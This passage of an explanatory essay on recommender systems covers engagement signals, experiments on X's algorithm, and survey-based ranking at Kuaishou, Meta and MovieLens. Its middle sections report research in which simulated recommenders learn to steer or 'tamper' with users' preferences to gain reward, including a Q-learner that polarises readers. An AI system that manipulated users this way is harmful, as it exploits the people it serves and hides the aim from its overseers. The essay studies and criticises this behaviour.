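The partisan gap could have other explanations. Posts that were popular across the platform fitted Republicans' values better, so an algorithm that favours popular posts would produce a gap even if nobody argued with posts they disliked. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that right-wing content might be more common on X, or that partisans might react differently to posts they dislike, but that he didn't want to speculate. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by claiming that users engage more with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts in the study went mainly to posts that matched people's values.

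X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, posted a reply saying that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He said the company knew that angry replies led people to see more angry content, and that its prediction of replies was the largest contributor to ragebait. In the previous month it had given this prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

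Bier could see data the researchers couldn't, so his account is the best support so far for the idea that replies drive the problem. But outsiders can't check the reduction he claimed, because he didn't say how the company measures ragebait. The change also came long after the researchers collected their data, so it doesn't contradict what they found.

### The case for engagement signals

Engagement data have the advantage of being plentiful. A feed records some response to every impression, whereas most users rarely answer a survey or press "show less". A company that trained only on stated preferences would know very little about most people and almost nothing about new items. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and want platforms to give stated preferences more weight without discarding engagement.

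Engagement often reflects interest. In the study of X, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the "actual" recommender beat random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off. The two recommenders also agreed quite often. If the three groups were equal in size, both would have picked the same article out of ten for about four people in ten.

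Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words, because what people say they want may not predict what they do. A viewer may ask for documentaries and never watch one. When the two recommenders of Khambatta and colleagues disagreed, 60 per cent of the people offered the "ideal" article preferred to get a random one instead. Answers may also reflect a wish to look good to whoever is asking (social desirability) or to please the researchers.

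This objection also applies to the evidence for stated preferences. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions may say afterwards that doing so made her better off. Both answers may come from the same idea of how a sensible person behaves, so their agreement doesn't prove that she benefited. A stronger test would use evidence other than her opinion, such as whether she did anything about her pension.

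The economists' argument, however, works best when a choice requires people to give up something significant. Someone who spends a large sum on a car has usually thought about it, whereas someone who spends thirty seconds on one more clip may not have made a decision at all, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Young adults and their ideal news feeds

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to limit the effect of social desirability. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same kinds of source, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone engaged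 with a low-quality kind of source but gave it one coin or none. They judged quality mainly by outside ratings of the sources.

Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. One participant recalled liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then getting many similar posts they didn't want.

These results can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who had none. Their recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people they assessed had one, but the definition makes a gap easy to find. Ten coins for eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so a person with no strong preferences could easily give a source one coin. The tasks themselves also make a gap more likely, because the coin task gives people time to think and a limited number of coins, while the other rewards quick reactions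 and allows any number of them.

In the main part of the study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 participants for an hour each. Each participant chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a pool of 15 into an ideal news feed for that person. Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants wouldn't have to defend their own habits. The researchers then compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement.

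The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Participants also found them more satisfying. But the engagement ranking was the same for everyone, so it was a weaker baseline than a real feed that adapts to each user.

Unlike Milli and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no sign of an echo chamber. The participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, and participants said they wanted diversity. The researchers had chosen posts from across the political spectrum for the pool, and 30 per cent of the participants were independents, so variety was easier to achieve than in many real feeds.

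Milli and colleagues asked people which tweets they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else. Designing for someone else may have spared participants some embarrassment, but it may also have encouraged them to idealise, since it is easier to put opposing views in a stranger's feed than to read them regularly.

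## When recommendations change the user

Asking users what they want is reliable only if the feed hasn't already changed their preferences. A user who has watched clips of people arguing every night for a year may ask for more of them, even if he would have turned them down at the start. A company that judges its model by how well it predicts his behavior will record the change as an improvement, because a user with one strong habit is easy to predict.

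### Learning and steering

A model's error can fall for two reasons. The model may fit people's present behaviour better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. Or its deployment may move people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement. The performative risk of θ, its average loss on the data it would itself produce, is then

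PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data. The bracket is the change in that loss once the new model has altered the data, so a negative value means that steering has lowered the loss.

In the earlier example, the probability of watching is 0.1 + 0.6 × prediction. The loss here is half the squared error, and the service currently makes the stable prediction, 0.25.

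| New prediction | Loss on today's data | Change due to steering | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.225 | 0.150 |

As before, a prediction of 0 does worse than the current one on today's data but better after deployment, because fewer people watch and users' behavior becomes easier to predict. All of the improvement comes from steering users, since the service has learned nothing new about them.

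Steering can also push users toward watching. If the probability of watching were 0.1 + 0.9 × prediction, a prediction of 1 would make everyone watch and reduce the loss to zero.

Ordinary retraining minimises only the first term, so it doesn't search for the prediction of 0. It may still move people by accident, since every new model changes the data. Methods that minimise the loss after deployment do search for such predictions. One deploys slightly different models and moves towards those with lower losses. Another treats the models as options in a bandit problem and can rule some out without trying them. Suppose the engineers know that changing the prediction by an amount *d* moves the watch rate by at most 0.6*d*, but don't know in which direction. They can work out from their existing data that a prediction of 0 would give a loss between 0.05 and 0.20. That might be lower than 0.094,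 so it is worth a trial. A prediction of 1 would give a loss of at least 0.15, so they can discard it.

A company can gain from steering people only if it can influence them; otherwise, it can only learn about them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause with any of the actions being considered. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and two companies with interchangeable services have none. Social networks are hardly interchangeable, because people can't easily take their contacts and followers to a rival.

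In the example, the service changes what people watch by moving an item up or down the screen, which may not change their tastes. But a system could also get better results by changing those tastes.

### Simulations in which changing people pays

A news site can make clicks easier to predict by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing the interests of those who stay. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve its score. The incentive is "hidden" if training would never lead the system to act on it, for example because each training step is based only on the immediate result. They asked whether a different training method could reveal a hidden incentive while the score stayed the same.

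One of their tests is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, and programs with ordinary training almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Those that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when compared, so the training copied them.

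Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed. Although it was set to give no weight to future rewards, the program still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the wrong move. Setting a system to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

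Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Whenever it put an article at the top, the reader became more interested in that topic, and readers grew more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way had changed their readers more than equally accurate ordinary ones.

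The simulation assumes that articles change people's interests, so it is not evidence that they do. It does show that the training method can affect how much a system exploits such an effect. The proposed remedy was to rotate each system among separate audiences so that it would not benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

Some recommenders are explicitly designed to maximize long-term results. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which sequences bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, worry that such a system will learn to change users' opinions because the changed users click more. They call this "user tampering".

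Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes the user more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side, with the chance rising to as much as 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

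A rough calculation shows how tampering could increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user at the initial rate. If showing eight right-wing articles first raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75 per cent, those eight would get about 0.8 clicks and the other 22 recommendations, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The Q-learning system found a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although they got few clicks, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It could not influence centrists, so it showed them articles that matched their existing tastes. The system also used these strategies on types of user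 that were absent from its training.

A cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system tampered even though safer policies did about as well. But Q-learning converges on the best policy in a problem this small, so it will learn to tamper if doing so raises the reward even slightly. The crude policy also tampered to some extent, since about a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user came from the opposing side.

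### What a penalty for changing preferences costs

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company deploys it, and to train the recommender to avoid those changes. In their simulation, people drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Someone who sees mostly football, for example, may come to like it. Simulated users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so the recommender gets more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

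The researchers first trained a neural network to infer users' preferences from what the system had shown them and what they had chosen. It did so almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. They then judged the changes in users' preferences by two standards: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

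The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged in three ways. The short-sighted systems maximise the immediate result, and the long-term systems maximise the total. The versions "with penalty" are trained on an equal mix of all three values, so they scored lower in training if they moved users far from either standard.

| Value judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
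|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system got the most engagement, by changing its users' preferences until they made choices their earlier selves would have found worthless. With the penalty, its recommendations scored well by all three standards, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly. The penalty also worked when they trained the system on the neural network's imitation of users, as a company would have to do in practice.

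The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would do better by changing users' preferences, and they note that this need not be true of every real service. They also had to assume a formula linking preferences to choices. A real company could check whether the formula predicts clicks, but it has no record of users' true preferences to compare with its estimates of them.

The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less. A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), explains why neither a short nor a long horizon is safe in general. A system with a short horizon can't learn to influence users slowly or benefit from doing so, but it also doesn't account for delayed harms. Suppose a clickbait headline gets 10 points of engagement today but leaves the reader disillusioned, which cuts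 engagement on each later day from 6 points to 4. Clickbait scores higher over one day (10 points against 6) but lower over four (22 against 24). YouTube became interested in longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A long horizon has the opposite weakness, because it can favor changing the user's preferences. The 2024 paper proves this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the user gives higher average rewards after the change, causing it becomes the best policy over a long enough period, because the gain eventually outweighs any fixed loss of reward along the way.

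### Whose preferences should count?

Once a recommendation has changed someone's preferences, there may be no neutral way to judge whether it served that person well. The 2024 paper gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and is glad to see them. The system should never show him such material according to his original preferences, even after he has changed, but should always show it according to his new ones.

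The record of Bob's reactions doesn't show whether his original or later preferences should count. Suppose the system had introduced him to opera instead of conspiracy theories, and he disliked it at first but came to love it. His recorded reactions could be the same, yet many people would say that his later preferences should count. People who treat the two cases differently do so because of their views about conspiracy theories and opera, which aren't in the record.

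Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards:

| Standard | Preferences that decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on them |
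| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often rules out almost everything |
| Myopic | Those at the moment, for the immediate result only | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks roughly follows the real-time standard. If Bob's first conspiracy video counts as −100 and each later one as +100, the total becomes positive with the third video. Under the final standard, converting him is worthwhile from the start, because only his opinion after he converts counts.

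The initial standard protects Bob if he begins as a sceptic, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he joined, it would have the system keep him one, and even draw him back to his old beliefs if he began to doubt them. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a similar problem with rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user instead of actual clicks. Someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting recommendations based on their earlier interests.

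Initial preferences can even justify changing a person. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he became.

The unanimous standard accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This allows influence that the person would welcome under any of those preferences, such as good teaching. In Bob's case the two sets of preferences disagree completely, so the standard permits only inaction.

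Several of these standards depend on knowing how people would have changed without the system. An empty feed is hardly a useful comparison, so engineers have to choose another baseline. Random recommendations remove the system's choice of items, but they still expose people to things they might never have sought out. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

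Another approach is to limit the size of the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for a system's total influence on a person's preferences, plus a limit on each step, both measured against a reference policy. Suppose a woman divides her interest equally between cooking and politics, and would continue to do so under the reference policy. With a limit of 2 percentage points per step and a total budget of 10, a feed could move her to 60 per cent politics in five steps, and would then have to stop. Such limits guard against fast or large shifts without requiring anyone to decide which preferences are best. But a limit on distance alone does not distinguish a new interest in gambling from a new interest in gardening, and it offers less protection if the reference policy is badly chosen.

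Users may also protect themselves from a feed's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. The idea draws partly on "hedonic adaptation", the tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. If opinions work like this, people can undo the influence by using the feed's recommendations less.

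### Experiments on political attitudes

The best recent evidence on whether a feed changes people's opinions is an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023, the researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed their political views before and after. Some users had started on the chronological feed and others on the algorithmic one, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

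Gauthier and colleagues report that switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), opinions on the war in Ukraine also shifted. The change in priorities may partly reflect attention, since someone who reads more about crime may rank it higher without changing her mind about what to do. Attention explains the changes in views on Trump and Ukraine less well.

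The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that such identities may take longer to change than opinions on current issues. The experiment lasted seven weeks, so it can't show whether these identities would have changed later.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the researchers had not expected such a one-sided result. They attribute it to the accounts users began following while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and they began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the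 accounts a person follows, so the algorithm's earlier choices continued to affect what people saw.

Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, says the study showed that the effects on opinion persist after a return to the chronological feed. The paper's abstract says only that the results "suggest" persistence. The evidence is indirect, because the people who returned to the chronological feed had already been using the algorithm when the study began, so the researchers had not seen whether it changed their opinions in the first place. It may have changed their views lastingly years earlier, or it may never have affected them much. People who stay with an algorithmic feed could also differ in many ways from people who choose a chronological one. The continued following makes a lasting change more plausible, but the researchers did not randomly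 vary whom people followed. To test persistence directly, they would have to switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again, and survey the same people some months later.

The result also makes it harder to treat a chronological feed as a neutral comparison. Milli and colleagues used one as the comparison in their audit of Twitter. If the algorithm had influenced whom people followed, the chronological feed already reflected part of its effect, and the audit may have missed that part.

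In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, and published the results in 2023. People spent much less time on the platforms, but Costa, writing for Bocconi University, notes that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Another experiment in the same project cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also without measurably changing their attitudes.

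These results are consistent with those of the X study. The Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who had already used it. One half of the X study did the same and also found little change. Nature Asia points out that the earlier experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. Only the other half of the X study shows what happens when people start using an algorithm.

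In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments on video recommendations with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. The site recommended a balanced mix of videos to some people and a mix slanted towards one side to others, to imitate a "filter bubble" in which a person sees mostly agreeable views. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on opinions about policy.

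| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on attitudes | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm on | Chronological to algorithmic feed | About 7 weeks | More conservative on some issues, none detected on party identity | That opinions would drift back later |
| X, algorithm off | Algorithmic to chronological feed | About 7 weeks | Little | Lasting effects of earlier use |
| Facebook and Instagram | Algorithmic to chronological feed | 3 months | None measurable | Lasting effects of earlier use |
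| YouTube-style site | Balanced or slanted recommendations | Short-term | Limited | Slow effects of long use |

The experiment on the imitation YouTube is good evidence that a brief run of one-sided videos does not radicalise most viewers. It is weaker evidence about years of use, or about a small minority who react strongly, since an average over thousands of people can hide them. The experiment also tested for polarisation, in which a feed makes people more extreme in the views they already hold. Such a test could miss a feed that moves everyone in the same direction, as X's appears to have done.

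All four comparisons changed the feeds of individuals while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Like ordinary A/B tests, they don't measure what would happen if a company changed everyone's feed and politicians, journalists and activists adapted their posts. The X result is also dated, because the company has since replaced the ranking system it used in 2023.

### Influence without an aim

An effect on users' attitudes does not show that the system was designed or trained to produce it. Twitter's 2023 ranking formula gave weight to responses such as likes and replies, but none to a user's later opinions. If posts by conservative activists drew more of those responses, the formula would have promoted them, and this could have shifted users' opinions as a by-product. The experiment on X measured the effect of the whole algorithm, so it can't show whether the shift was a by-product, a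 choice by the company or a strategy the model had learned.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Their system met this condition, because without polarisation there would be no reason to show right-wing articles to a left-wing user who rarely clicks on them. Nobody can retrain X's model in such a world, but as an approximation, a company could train one recommender for immediate responses and another for engagement over several months, give each to a random group of users, and survey both groups. If the second recommender moved opinions further, and towards views associated with heavier use, that would be some evidence that it had learned to exploit the change.

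A negative result would not make the feed harmless. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive from a system does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. A ranker that promotes whatever people click on today can change what they believe next year, even though nothing in its training rewards that change.

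## Asking users directly and ranking by other signals

A video service can ask viewers what they think of the quarrel clip, but few will answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that Kuaishou shows on about 0.5 per cent of video views. Viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of these questionnaires. Ten million views therefore yield about 50,000 questionnaires and fewer than 1,000 answers, although the app can record a viewing time for all ten million. To rank videos by satisfaction, the company has to predict the answers that people didn't give.

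### How a few answers become a ranking signal

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The service picks some impressions, preferably at random, and asks a question during or just after the item.
2. Engineers weight the answers so that people who rarely respond count for more, using the same inverse propensities that correct a log.
3. They train a model to predict the answer from things the service knows about every impression, such as the user's history and the predicted chance of a like.
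4. The service runs this model on each candidate item and adds its output to the ranking score.

In the earlier example with three items, suppose the service ranks by P(watch) + *w*·P(worthwhile), where the second probability is the predicted share of watchers who would call the item worthwhile. The quarrel clip scores 0.30 + 0.30*w* and the cooking lesson 0.20 + 0.80*w*, so the lesson overtakes the clip once *w* exceeds 0.2. The favourite series scores 0.40 + 0.80*w* and stays first at every weight, although most of its viewers would have found it without the recommendation. A survey can measure whether watchers found an item worthwhile, but not how they would have responded without the recommendation.

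The results also depend on when the question appears. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that answers would be based on real viewing, but it leaves out people who skip sooner. Suppose 60 of every 100 people stay long enough and 70 per cent of them are satisfied, while only 10 per cent of the other 40 would say they were. The true rate is 46 per cent, but the survey result is 70 per cent. Weighting can't correct this, because the people who skip are never asked.

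Weighting also fails if people's opinions affect whether they respond. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it, and 10 per cent of those who liked it answer the survey, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Two-thirds of the answers will be favourable. Weights based on age or country won't remove the error if the same difference exists within every age group and country.

A further problem arises in training, where a thousand answers have little influence on a model that also learns from millions of viewing times. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own part of the neural network, plus a small set of additional parameters that can change quickly while the rest of the model stays fairly stable. They then used a method from the training of language models, direct preference optimisation, to pull the main ranker towards satisfying videos. For a video *a* that satisfied the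 user and a video *b* that didn't, the penalty is

−log σ(β·[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here π is the probability that the ranker gives a video, π₀ is the probability from a reference model, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the ranker and the reference give the same probabilities. It falls to 0.22 if the ranker gives *a* twice the reference probability and *b* half. The reference for language models is usually fixed, whereas Kuaishou's is the part of the network that learns from the questionnaires and keeps changing.

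Li and colleagues report that the method improved satisfaction in live tests. They support the validity of the answers by showing that people responded less than usual to videos they called unsatisfying and more than usual to those they called satisfying. This agreement suggests that people don't answer carelessly. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show which is right in those cases. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) relies even more on the same questionnaire, using it as an approximation of the truth to judge other rankers.

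### Meta's interest survey for Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses a survey to rank short videos in Facebook Reels. Each day it asks viewers in randomly selected sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5, and thousands answer. Engineers weight the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, reduce them to yes or no, and train a small model on them. The model, named after the User True Interest Survey (UTIS), estimates the probability that a given user would say yes to a given video.

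The model's predictions affect the ranking at two stages. In the final stage, videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost and those with a low one move down. In candidate retrieval, Meta uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests and find more videos that fit it.

Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing interests. In the table, precision is the share of videos labelled as matches that viewers also considered matches. Recall is the share of real matches that the system found.

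| | Earlier rules | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

If Meta calculated all three figures from the same answers, about 39 per cent of the videos were matches. A rule that labelled every video a mismatch would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better, but the earlier rules were a weak baseline. Out of 1,000 videos, the new model would label about 411 as matches, get 151 of those wrong, and miss another 133 that viewers would have called matches.

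Meta reports that live tests on more than 10 million users showed 5.4 per cent more high survey ratings, 6.84 per cent fewer low ratings and 5.2 per cent more engagement. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. These are the company's own results, and it gives neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. If 39 per cent of ratings were high at the start and the rise is relative, about 41 per cent would be high afterwards.

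The test is good evidence that the model leads more people to say that videos match their interests, but weaker evidence that Meta has found their "true" interests. Meta picks the sessions at random, but its ranker has already picked the videos in them, so the survey won't reveal that someone would love pottery videos if they never see one.

The UTIS model's inputs include the main ranker's engagement predictions as well as other facts about the user and the video. If the ranker underestimates someone's interest in pottery because it has never shown them any, its low predictions pass into the new model. *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback*, the accompanying paper by Mengxi Lv and colleagues, claims in its abstract (ACM RecSys, *Wednesday Poster Session*) that the model reduces "feedback bias". This is plausible up to a point, since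 the model could learn from the answers that, for instance, people often watch a certain kind of video to the end and then give it a low rating. But neither the abstract nor Meta's account measures the bias, and Meta lists bias in how it samples and delivers the survey as a problem still to solve.

Something can also match a person's interests without the person later being glad they watched it. The man who watched quarrels until one in the morning could truthfully answer "a great deal" and still regret the evening. Meta also counts higher retention (more people coming back) among the main signs of success, but he may return the next night and regret that too.

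### Asking whether people will come back

Another Meta team asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*, presented at a 2026 conference on social media research). The survey appeared at random after videos, including those that people had skipped, so it avoids the gap in Kuaishou's sample. The team also asked separate samples whether the video matched their interests, as in UTIS, and whether it was worth their time. Each of the three questions drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

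They then tried to predict whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. The starting model used 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the content and the person's age group, among other things. The table shows how adding one survey answer changed its accuracy. "Low-signal" users have little recorded activity.

| Model | All users | Low-signal users |
|---|---|---|
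| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The interest question, which Meta uses for Reels, added almost nothing. This doesn't contradict Meta's report that UTIS improved retention, because a question can help a ranker choose better videos even if it doesn't help forecast who will return tomorrow.

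A user's answer may also predict her return well even if it contains little information about the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say she is likely to return, whatever she has just watched, and her answer may be accurate because it describes her habits. A live test is better evidence because it shows what happens when the platform ranks by the predicted answers.

For the live test, the team trained a model to estimate the probability *p* of a positive answer for any user and video. The platform changed the ranking score only when the model was fairly confident:

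- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost, α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, it loses β·(0.38 − p).
- Otherwise its score stays the same.

With invented settings of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.50 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.10. The team chose the upper threshold so that about 80 per cent of boosted videos would deserve the boost, and accepted more mistakes at the lower threshold, where the target was 60 per cent.

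| Measure | Change after 14 days (%) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues call the changes percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but sessions per user is a count, so its change must be a percentage. The increase is tiny. If each person opened the app 100 times during the test, there would be one extra session for every 33 people. The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are larger and more interesting, since they suggest that people saw fewer videos they objected to. The paper lists only the statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which measures did not change significantly.

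Unlike an ordinary click, this signal gives a forecast of the user's future behaviour. It doesn't show whether coming back is good for the user. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day forecast and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users.

### Asking people before they watch

These surveys all ask about items the system has already shown. The film site MovieLens has tried asking people about films they haven't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used MovieLens records to compare people's forecasts of their own ratings with a recommender's forecasts.

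Between March 2023 and May 2024, a prompt on the site's homepage showed members a film and asked whether they had seen it. Those who hadn't could guess how they would rate it, from half a star to five stars. Members left 98.8 per cent of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. The answers included 26,020 distinct guesses, but only 551 of them, from 277 members, were followed by a rating from the same person at least a day later.

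Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with three recommenders they built. Matrix factorisation represents each member and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The neighbourhood model uses the member's ratings of similar films. The combined model uses all the other predictions, along with facts about the film and the member. The last column covers pairs of films that the same person later rated differently, for which random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

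| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

People predicted their own ratings better than any of the algorithms did. Their guesses also contained information the algorithms lacked, and adding them to the combined model cut its mean squared error by 26 per cent. A member may know, for example, that the trailer bored her, which no record of past ratings shows. Her earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about this one, so a site can't ask a few questions at the start and keep reusing the answers.

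The advantage is smaller for ranking films, which is a recommender's main task. The guesses clearly beat MovieLens at this, but their difference from the three new recommenders could be due to chance, partly because only 77 members had rated enough films for the comparison. In a comparison of only 27 members, where at least 90 days passed between guess and rating, the guesses ordered 56 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 66 per cent for matrix factorisation and 73 per cent for the neighbourhood model.

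Someone who guesses they would give a film four stars might later rate it four stars to be consistent. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used 238 films that members had rated at least a month before saying, in response to the prompt, that they hadn't seen them. The new guesses can't have affected the old ratings, yet the two had a correlation of 0.67. The algorithms did as well or slightly better on these films, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. The films were mostly old and popular and the members were heavy users, so the algorithms had plenty of data.

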